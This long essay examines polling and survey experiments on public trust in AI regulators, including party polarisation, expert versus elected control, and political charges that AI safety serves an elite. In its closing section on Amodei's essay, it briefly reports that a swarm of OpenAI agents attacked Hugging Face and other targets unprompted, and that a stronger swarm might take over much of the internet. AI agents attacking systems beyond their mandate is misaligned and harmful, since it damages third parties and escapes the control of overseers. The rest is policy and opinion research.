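Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports the shares of Americans who told the non-partisan Pew Research Center that they were "more concerned than excited" about AI. Among Democrats, the share rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50 per cent. The parties were level in 2025 because Democratic concern was rising while Republican concern was falling. By autumn 2026, in every poll that published party figures, Democrats were more than 20 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast.

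Opinion of the companies has changed in the same way. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans. Anthropic's scores from the two parties differed by only one point, although the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

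Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, reports a very similar result from a different question. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 53 and 65 per cent. Republicans' confidence in the industry has therefore risen, but most still have little or none. In November 2025, *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether they trusted technology companies to give safety enough priority. Fifty-eight per cent of Republicans and 78 per cent of Democrats distrusted them.

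This trend could weaken the argument for oversight that is now easiest to make to distrustful voters, that somebody should stand up to rich and powerful companies. If Republicans come to see those companies as allies, they may think the other party is using an AI regulator against them. That has not happened yet. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than President Trump, and the parties were closer on AI regulation than on any other issue. They were still 65 points apart, with 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans saying Harris would have done better, compared with gaps of about 75 points on immigration and the economy.

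AI is also a low priority for most voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that it ranked last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. When Navigator Research let people choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, the share who included AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. That put AI level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, at 61 per cent. Voters who have never had to weigh AI against other issues may hold sincere opinions about it and still drop them easily, especially once a politician they trust takes a position. Neither party was widely trusted on AI at the end of 2025. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 23 per cent trusted Democrats to handle it and 25 per cent trusted Republicans.

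### Whom voters would choose

In October 2026, Navigator Research asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Forty-eight per cent picked independent experts outside the government and the AI industry. A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, came second with 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, got 21 per cent each. Seventeen per cent trusted nobody on the list.

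This appears to contradict the idea that Americans are tired of experts. But respondents could choose three answers, so they could include independent experts without giving up their first preference, and about half still left them out. Navigator's summary also does not break down the answers by party, so the 48 per cent could include many Democrats who would normally prefer a federal agency but do not want the present administration to run it.

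In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before companies release them, with almost no difference between the parties. But when Verasight asked in its April poll who should be *primarily responsible* for AI safety, only 26 per cent named an independent third party, while 43 per cent named the companies and 28 per cent the government. The parties again gave similar answers, with 41 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans naming the companies.

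Nearly nine in ten Americans want independent experts to check AI systems, but only about a quarter want an independent body to have the main responsibility for safety. These results are compatible, just as people generally hold a carmaker responsible for the brakes on its cars and also want someone else to test them. This fits the idea that populists can accept expertise without accepting rule by experts. An oversight body has a stronger claim to public support if it presents itself as an inspector than if it claims to decide how society should use AI.

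The answers a poll offers also affect its result. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president, while about one in ten wanted nobody to do it. Those answers account for nearly the whole sample, so independent experts were not an option. Leaving them out makes self-regulation look like the public's favourite, though few people seem to want it when they think about who benefits. In Verasight's summer survey, 43 per cent thought that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

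Americans are also unsure which level of government should act. In the Annenberg survey, 52 per cent thought the federal government should take the lead rather than the states. *The AI Safety Majority*, a report by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, drew on a poll of 1,007 likely voters. Only 16 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of the Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half of all respondents would let the states act until Congress does.

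No official AI oversight body matches the description that Navigator's respondents liked best, because all such bodies belong to governments. Private evaluators such as METR come closest, but they currently have no legal powers.

### Trust in government under two presidents

In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 Americans how much they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted it a lot or somewhat, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to trust the EU (54 per cent) than their own country, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

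These answers would have been different under the previous president. Pew asked about confidence in the US government to regulate AI both in 2024, when Joe Biden was in office, and in February 2026. The table gives the share of each party with little or no confidence.

| | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |

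The partisan gap went from 16 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Few voters could have described the federal testing centre in either year, so hardly any of this change can be a judgement on its work. Most respondents were presumably judging the president. The reputation of any AI oversight body in the executive branch is likely to shift in a similar way each time the presidency changes party.

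Dislike of Democratic presidents explains only part of Republicans' distrust. After their own candidate had been in the White House for a year, three-fifths of Republicans still had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Winning the presidency had reduced that share by only nine points. Distrust rose more among Democrats after their loss than it fell among Republicans.

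Republicans also answered Pew's two questions quite differently under the same president. Thirty-eight per cent distrusted "the U.S." in March 2025, and 61 per cent lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" eleven months later. The change in wording probably matters more than any souring of opinion in between. Pew asked the 2025 question alongside parallel ones about the EU and China, so Republicans may have said they trusted "the U.S." partly out of patriotism, which the words "U.S. government" do not encourage.

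A federal AI agency was also popular in principle in polls from the Biden years. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people, in which 56 per cent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 per cent did not, while 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate it. The 33 per cent who picked an FDA-like agency in Navigator's 2026 poll do not show that support has collapsed, because respondents in 2023 judged an agency on its own merits, while those in 2026 compared it with alternatives, including a panel of independent experts that has no budget, director or record to criticise.

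### RAND's "none of the above"

The most detailed American survey of whom the public trusts with advanced AI comes from RAND. Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent answered 6 or higher, and 48 per cent gave the maximum. They then asked about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were a foreign government, the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

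The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion or declining to answer, and focus on the other respondents, more than half of whom chose one of the two partnerships. They conclude that Americans trust collaborative bodies to oversee AI. If the people who chose "none of the above" were rejecting every institution offered, the survey would instead support the conclusion that Americans overwhelmingly want oversight but the largest group trusts nobody to provide it.

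The list had no "don't know" option, so undecided and distrustful people both had to choose "none of the above". The study's regression gives some clues about who they were, because it estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of choosing a given institution over that answer. For people in households earning between $50,000 and $100,000 a year, the odds of choosing either kind of partnership were more than double those of the poorest group. Men were also much more likely than women to choose a public-private partnership or private firms over "none of the above". Poorer people and women generally answer "don't know" more often in political surveys, which supports RAND's reading, but low income also often goes with low trust.

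The results on monitoring are just as ambiguous. Each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 per cent, and the US government by about 12 per cent. It made no clear difference for public-private partnerships, and lowered the odds for private firms by about 9 per cent. People who care a lot about monitoring may deliberately prefer nobody to private firms. Or people who like private firms may see less need for monitoring than undecided people do. The regression includes neither party nor trust in institutions, and without these there is no way to tell an undecided respondent from a hostile one.

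The words "manage and operate" are also a problem because they describe running an AI system rather than checking it. Sargent and colleagues say they chose this wording because the public is more attuned to questions about who controls AI than to abstract questions about governance. They also note that some proposals would let only approved organisations operate the most powerful systems. Still, a person could want the government to inspect AI companies closely but not to run their models. Someone who thinks nobody should build such systems would also have to answer "none of the above". The survey is good evidence that people want oversight, but it provides little evidence about which overseer they would accept.

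For the same reason, the popularity of multinational partnerships, RAND's most surprising result, should not encourage anyone planning an international AI agency. In Fox's May poll, voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently. Only 21 per cent of Navigator's respondents picked an international organisation, even with three choices. RAND's respondents may have imagined a partnership of allies or of large companies, while the Navigator question mentioned the United Nations, which many American conservatives dislike.

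### An independent authority in eleven countries

The broadest survey extending beyond the United States covers 24,493 people in eleven countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the four largest Nordic countries. It was conducted in 2024 and 2025, before most of the public argument about the dangers of advanced AI. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that a majority in every country supported creating an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. Support ranged from around 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in the United Kingdom.

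Italy is a useful test because populist parties have won large shares of the vote there, and 60 per cent of Italians still support an independent authority. Most populist voters could nevertheless be opposed, since a majority of that size doesn't depend on their support. The survey's main finding on the radical right is about regulating AI at work. Researchers described different effects of AI on employment and asked how strictly the government should regulate it. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules overall, but radical-right voters responded to job losses as much as anyone else did.

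Sacchi and Buzzelli see an opening here for progressive parties, because they think a rift is already emerging between the populist right and the big technology companies. The result matters more immediately for oversight bodies, because the official testers described earlier concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, while radical-right voters care about jobs at least as much as other people do. An agency that never mentions employment could do excellent work and still seem irrelevant to these voters, who might reasonably suspect that experts with secure careers had decided which dangers count.

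European voters may also feel less urgency. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Half of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. Continental Europe, where the public is least alarmed, is also the only one of the three places whose AI regulator has strong legal powers.

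### The public or the billionaires

Pollsters rarely ask about AI in populist terms. An exception is the September 2026 poll in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. Gold reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development. Half of the voters also thought AI was moving too fast.

The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry worked hard to defeat when he ran for Congress. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, reports that Bores wants to get the Democratic Party to agree on AI. Bores told Gioino that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs", and his own poll shows why the choice of question matters. Very few Americans will say they want billionaires to make decisions for them on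 any subject. If the alternative had been "companies that understand the technology", the public would probably have won by a smaller margin.

The question also left out the experts who do the overseeing. A voter who wants the public to decide might be content for Congress to set up an agency and for scientists to staff it. Another might see well-paid scientists in San Francisco or Washington as much the same as the billionaires. Both would give Bores's pollster the same answer. The result confirms that AI companies are a convenient elite for populists of either party to oppose, but it doesn't show whether voters see these experts as part of that elite or as part of the people.

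### Support for a body that does not exist yet

Most of these questions are about institutions that respondents have to imagine. People can give an imaginary regulator whatever qualities they like, so a Republican who wants a tough, patriotic agency and a Democrat who wants one free from presidential control may both support "an independent authority" and discover their disagreement only when someone appoints its director.

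More than four in five Britons in the eleven-country survey supported an independent AI authority. In Stone's survey, most Britons had either an unfavourable opinion or no opinion of the AI Security Institute, the existing body closest to such an authority. The comparison is rough because the institute is not a regulator and the surveys took place at different times, but it suggests that little of the support for an independent authority automatically carries over to the institute.

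Perceived legitimacy depends on what people do when they dislike a decision, and none of these polls presented respondents with a decision they might dislike. A pollster could tell people that an agency had delayed an AI system that might help their sick mother, or had approved one they believed would take their job, and then ask whether the agency had the right to decide. Experiments on the design of regulators come closer to this by making people choose between packages of features, as Lundgren and Tallberg did in seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

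Even poll questions about strong powers tend to leave out the hardest part, which is establishing that a system is dangerous. In Verasight's summer survey, 80 per cent of Americans supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky AI system. That proposal is hard to oppose when the system is already described as risky. In a real case, the agency's scientists would call the system dangerous, the company would call it safe and hire scientists who agreed, and politicians would take sides. Voters would then have to decide whether to believe the agency, and many who want AI regulated have little confidence in the government that would regulate it.

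## Experiments on regulator design, party cues and messengers

Poll respondents usually judge one thing at a time, so the same person can support strict safety rules, rapid innovation, a national regulator and an international one. In experiments, researchers can make people choose between these options. They can also change one detail, such as the party that supports a proposal, for a random group of respondents and measure how much support changes.

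### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, about 2,000 of them in the United States. Respondents first read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in one area, which was the workplace, policing or warfare. They then saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI in that area, such as these:

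| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would apply at the | national level | international level |

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred and rated every proposal from 1 to 7. They did this nine times, three times for each area. The survey software randomly chose one of two versions for each of three features, so there were eight possible proposals.

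Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, distrust technology firms or dislike international rules, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. But because features varied randomly across the 256,302 proposals that respondents considered, safety proposals appeared about as often with technology firms as with governments, and about as often at the national level as at the international level. These other features therefore cancel out when researchers compare all the safety proposals with all the innovation proposals.

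A feature's marginal mean is the percentage of proposals with that feature that respondents chose. Respondents always choose one of two proposals, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50 per cent. Safety had a marginal mean of about 56 per cent and innovation about 44.

These figures understate how often safety wins a direct contest with innovation. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so one had to win and the other lose whatever respondents thought of safety. Those pairs pull both averages towards 50 per cent. To reach 56 per cent overall, safety must have won about 61 per cent of its direct contests with innovation.

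### A clear preference for safety and a faint one for government

The table gives the gaps between marginal means, in percentage points.

| | All seven countries | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12.5 | 16.8 | 22.2 | 21.0 |
| Government over technology firms | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| International over national rules | 2.9 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

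Americans chose about 58 per cent of the safety proposals and 42 per cent of the innovation proposals. Their preference for government over technology firms was small but statistically significant. They had no clear preference between national and international rules. This fits the Fox poll, where American voters split almost evenly on coordinating AI regulation with other countries.

The preference for government looks even weaker next to the effect of the order in which proposals appeared. Respondents chose the first proposal 56 per cent of the time, giving it an advantage of nearly 12 points, about four times the effect of whether governments or companies would write the rules. The random assignment of features keeps this order effect from distorting the results, but the effect suggests that many respondents had no firm opinion.

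The preference for government also grew as people went through the survey. Compared with the first area they considered, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average over all three was only 2.9 points, it must have been close to zero in the first area. Government had a significant advantage over technology firms in policing and warfare, but not in the workplace. This could be a problem for AI agencies, because jobs are the AI issue on which radical-right voters in Europe want strict rules as much as anyone else does.

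As Lundgren and Tallberg expected, people on the left preferred government regulation more strongly than people on the right, but the difference was modest, and ideology predicted little about preferences on the other two features. They measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, so the result concerns economic views, not party loyalty. When the American presidency passed from one party to the other, so did the higher level of confidence in the government to regulate AI, and questions like these would not detect such a change.

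People with more confidence in their national government preferred government authority more strongly than people with less. Even those who trusted technology firms slightly preferred government. The survey did not measure populist attitudes, so low trust in government is its closest proxy for voters who might see AI oversight as rule by an elite.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and the gap in favour of government was 8.6 points larger. If this is right, the people most likely to staff an AI agency favour government authority more than the public does and are less concerned with safety, which opponents of the agency could use against it.

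The elite result may partly reflect differences between countries. About 35 per cent of Chinese respondents and 48 per cent of Indian respondents had high incomes, compared with about 13 per cent in the United States, Britain and Germany. Respondents in China and India also had the weakest preferences for safety, and those in China had by far the strongest preference for government. An elite group with many Chinese and Indian members would therefore care less about safety even if rich and poor people agreed within every country. Lundgren and Tallberg report no adjustment for this and describe the comparison as exploratory.

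The design of a regulator made only a moderate difference. According to the study's statistical model, people would choose the most popular combination (safety, government and international rules) about 59 per cent of the time and the least popular about 41 per cent. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

The experiment did not vary whether experts, politicians or ordinary citizens would decide. "Government authorities" could mean a minister, a congressional committee or an independent agency staffed by scientists, and a distrustful voter might feel differently about each.

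### Experts, parliaments and referendums

*Bring in the Experts?*, by the political scientist Eri Bertsou, varied who would decide. In 2017, 7,357 people in Germany, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania each compared two ways of making policy on one of five issues. Each process had three stages: designing the policy, making the final decision and overseeing how the policy was carried out. Elected representatives, independent experts or the EU could be responsible for each stage, and the final decision could also be made by national referendum.

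The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a process when independent experts took the place of elected representatives.

| Role given to experts | All five issues | Climate change | Security and counter-terrorism | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | +9.1 | +18.1 | +10.3 | +7.0 |
| Taking the final decision | +0.3 | +7.5 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Overseeing how it is carried out | +8.9 | +12.9 | +11.8 | +6.9 |

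People liked having experts draft and oversee policy. Giving experts the final decision had no clear effect except on climate change, where it made the process more popular. A referendum made a process about 5 points more popular than a vote in parliament, and an EU decision made it 6.5 points less popular.

AI was not among the issues. Security may be the best comparison for the work of official AI testers, although climate change is more like AI as a scientific subject. The choice of comparison matters because experts gained support as decision-makers on climate change and, if anything, lost it on security.

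The survey's wording for the last stage had "an appointed team of independent experts" overseeing implementation and progress, which fairly describes a testing institute with no legal powers. It also supports the idea that an AI body would be more popular as an inspector than as the authority in charge. A body that can order a company to withdraw a model, as the EU AI Office can, is closer to making the final decision, and expertise would probably add less to its popularity.

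Little in these results suggests a revolt against experts. In six of the seven countries, people were about as willing to let experts decide as to let parliament decide. The exception was Poland, where people were 8 points less likely to choose a process if experts made the final decision, and almost 10 points more likely if there was a referendum.

Distrust of politicians increased the appeal of experts. In the regression, the bonus for expert design is 20 points for a person with a trust score of zero and shrinks by 3.5 points with each step up the scale. The bonus for expert oversight starts at 15 points and falls more slowly. People with high trust in national politics did not prefer experts to elected representatives. Distrust also increased the appeal of referendums, by almost exactly as much as it increased the appeal of expert design. The typical distrustful respondent apparently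 wants experts to write and supervise the policy and the public to approve it.

That is somewhat encouraging for AI oversight. But Bertsou measured trust in the national government and parliament, not in experts, and did not measure populist attitudes. The average could therefore hide a large group of people who despise politicians and would also reject any panel of experts.

The survey also described its experts as independent. Bertsou acknowledges that people who like the idea of independent experts may disagree about which experts are independent. Opponents of a real agency would start by challenging its independence, asking who used to employ its staff and who paid for their research. In *Beyond Neutrality*, Zenklusen, Krishnan and Bertsou have since designed an experiment to test whether more diverse panels of experts win more trust.

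Two conjoint experiments vary the design of an AI regulator. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán showed 1,200 Spaniards descriptions of an AI agency for the EU. They varied its management board and ethics review committee, including how member states were represented, which interest groups took part and whether the agency's decisions were binding. In *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026) varied the role of outside groups in AI regulation for respondents in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. Neither conference abstract gives results, so it is still unknown whether having trade unionists or consumer advocates on the board would make an AI agency more acceptable to distrustful voters.

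### Party cues

Conjoint experiments on regulators usually leave out political parties. But many voters who know nothing else about a real proposal know which parties its supporters and opponents side with.

In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Students tended to support whichever plan their own party was said to favour, but believed they had judged it on its content. If voters react to AI agencies in the same way, the reasons they give for liking or disliking an agency may be a poor guide to what changed their minds.

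Ma and Miles (2025) tested party cues in two experiments on a hypothetical American free trade agreement. Trade agreements are a reasonable comparison for AI oversight because most people have a general attitude to trade but know little about what a particular agreement contains. Support fell significantly when respondents learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. An AI agency could therefore lose Republican support if prominent Democrats praised it often enough, even if no Republican attacked it. Encouragingly, respondents who received these cues were also more likely to look for further information.

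Experiments on AI itself have mostly used politicians without a party. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted growth and promised to promote the technology. A third version combined the two.

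Among people shown no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. So an unknown politician with no party label can shift opinion slightly, and more easily towards intervention than against it.

The statements also brought people's views closer together, since those who began with a favourable view of the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement and those who began with an unfavourable view responded more to the optimistic one. When parties have already divided over an issue, people often dismiss whatever contradicts their views. AI was apparently not yet such an issue in late 2024. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators, found broad support in both parties for early AI policy and attributed it partly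 to the lack of established party cues.

American voters now have more party cues, such as President Trump's rejection of a slowdown, and The Washington Times reported that Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies have diverged. A 2024 experiment that mentioned no party therefore probably underestimates how differently voters would now react to the same words from Trump and from a leading Democrat.

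### Attacks on a source of expertise

Critics of an AI agency may accuse its staff of bias instead of disputing its findings. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this kind of attack on ChatGPT rather than on a human expert. In their survey experiment, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with the chatbot about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. This warning made the chatbot 28 per cent less persuasive.

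That is a large effect for one short message, but almost three-quarters of the persuasion remained. Accusing a testing institute of partisan bias might similarly reduce its reports' influence among one party's supporters but leave most of it intact.

The loss may well be larger for an agency, however. A chatbot can answer a participant's particular objections, whereas most voters would hear about an agency's report only through the news. Politicians they trust would repeat the charge of bias. Accepting a correction about economics is also much easier than accepting a ban on a product you use or a rule that threatens your job. On the other hand, the agency could defend itself, whereas nobody defended the chatbot.

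### Messengers and risks

There is little evidence on whether the right messenger can win over sceptics of AI oversight, as its supporters sometimes hope. In an experiment on AI's environmental effects, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but a negative account of those effects increased support for regulation and a positive one reduced it.

Religious leaders and well-known politicians may have more influence. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that American voters agreed more strongly with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The three men hold different opinions about AI, so voters may have preferred the content of the Pope's and Hawley's statements, regardless of the speaker. To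 measure the effect of the messenger, a pollster would have to show every respondent the same statement and randomly choose which of the three men to attribute it to.

The result is still useful for persuading Republicans, since it suggests they can hear the case for restraint from people on their own side. It is less informative about whether they would accept an agency. Hawley can criticise AI companies without asking anybody to trust a federal testing centre, and a voter can agree with the Pope that AI should serve human beings without agreeing to let engineers in Washington decide when it does.

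The risk a message describes may matter more than who delivers it. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias randomly assigned 1,310 people in the United States and the EU to read about disinformation, job losses or children's safety online. Reading about disinformation or children's safety changed conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals'. Liberals supported regulation more strongly overall, so fewer of them may have been left to persuade.

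An agency that wants conservative support therefore has some reason to work on children's safety. Disinformation is a riskier subject, because conservatives may worry about false information produced by AI and still object strongly to officials deciding what is false.

### What survey choices can predict

Conjoint experiments have predicted real decisions well in at least one setting. Some Swiss towns used to vote on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. In 2015, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared those votes with survey experiments about imaginary applicants, and found that the same characteristics mattered by similar amounts in both. But Swiss voters had received a leaflet listing each applicant's characteristics, so the real decision closely resembled the survey. American voters will hear about an AI agency from people who want them to like it or hate it, rather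 than from a neutral list of its features.

People also do much less than they say they will. Battiston and colleagues let respondents choose a petition about AI during the survey and gave them a link to sign it on a public website afterwards. About 43 per cent said they would sign, and about 3 per cent did. Some of the others probably meant it but did not bother to follow the link. Even so, it would be a mistake for a politician to count on the 43 per cent to defend an AI agency in a budget fight. The agency's opponents may be no more energetic, but a few determined ones with money can achieve a good deal while everyone else is indifferent.

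The experiments on design also leave out how well a regulator performs. Bertsou told respondents nothing about the outcome of each process, to isolate what they thought of the process itself, and notes that outcomes usually have a stronger effect on whether people accept a decision. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies* reports an experiment in six countries with 752 people who deal with regulators in their work, including politicians, officials and representatives of regulated companies. Their trust depended on the agency's performance and not on whether it was national or European, though the general public may judge differently.

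For these reasons, the experiments are more useful for ranking designs than for predicting how much support a design would keep under attack. Even the ranking might change, because an attack can make a popular feature unpopular. Opponents would call "independent experts" unelected, and would call "government authorities" the president's people or the deep state, depending on the speaker. Researchers could test this by showing half of their respondents an attack on an agency by a politician from the respondents' own party, and comparing how willing the two halves are to accept an agency decision they dislike.

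## Accusations that AI oversight serves an elite, and how far they are true

For more than a year, some of the most powerful opponents of an AI regulator in American politics have argued that AI oversight serves a small elite. Opponents strongly influence what the public hears about a regulator, whereas in survey experiments researchers control what people hear. Critics on the right usually identify the elite as a network of rich donors, former Democratic officials and one company, Anthropic, while critics on the left mean AI companies in general.

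### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. On 14 October that year, replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. According to this theory, a large company frightens legislators into passing rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't.

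Other officials and allies soon widened the charge from one company to a whole movement. Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". By November, Sacks was talking about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", where "doomer" means someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described him as alleging a $1 billion plot to turn the public against AI. In this version of the charge, the elite are donors who have duped ordinary people into disliking AI.

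In March 2026, Sacks extended the accusation to former officials. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, quotes his post: "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work". His answer was Anthropic. The post had nearly 60 million views.

The dispute intensified that September, when an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI threatened humanity's existence. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) reports that Coxon was 27 and had worked there for four months. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the wider alarm was a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation, tied to the coming elections. A charge like this needs evidence of coordination, such as messages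 or payments. Good timing isn't enough, because people who want attention for a warning also choose when to give it.

### Amodei's proposal and Trump's reply

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay Dario Amodei published on 12 September, turned this into an argument about institutions. He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since roughly the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

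Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting the training of models.

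He compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is, because American bank supervisors are public officials with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. Even so, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who stay only as long as the company wants them have more reason to be deferential.

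President Trump replied on 14 September in a series of posts, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and writing that "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, also quotes his alternative to regulation, "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". An earlier version, Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), includes his explanation that people worried about AI only because the United States was so far ahead, and his appeal, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

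Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump put AI danger in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Basu thought the argument suited Trump because it gave him a familiar opponent, "an elite 'expert' class telling him no". But in the posts that the Associated Press quoted, Trump attacked AI executives and unnamed conspirators rather than government testers, who work for him.

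Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question conflicts with Sacks's theory, because the same rule can't both bankrupt Anthropic and entrench it. Asking for strict rules is a poor way to capture a regulator if those rules would ruin the company. If they would protect it from competitors instead, it has an ordinary commercial reason to ask for them, which answers Trump's question.

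Trump did not reject outside experts for long either. Within about two weeks of calling AI danger a hoax, he endorsed a voluntary version of Amodei's first step. On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

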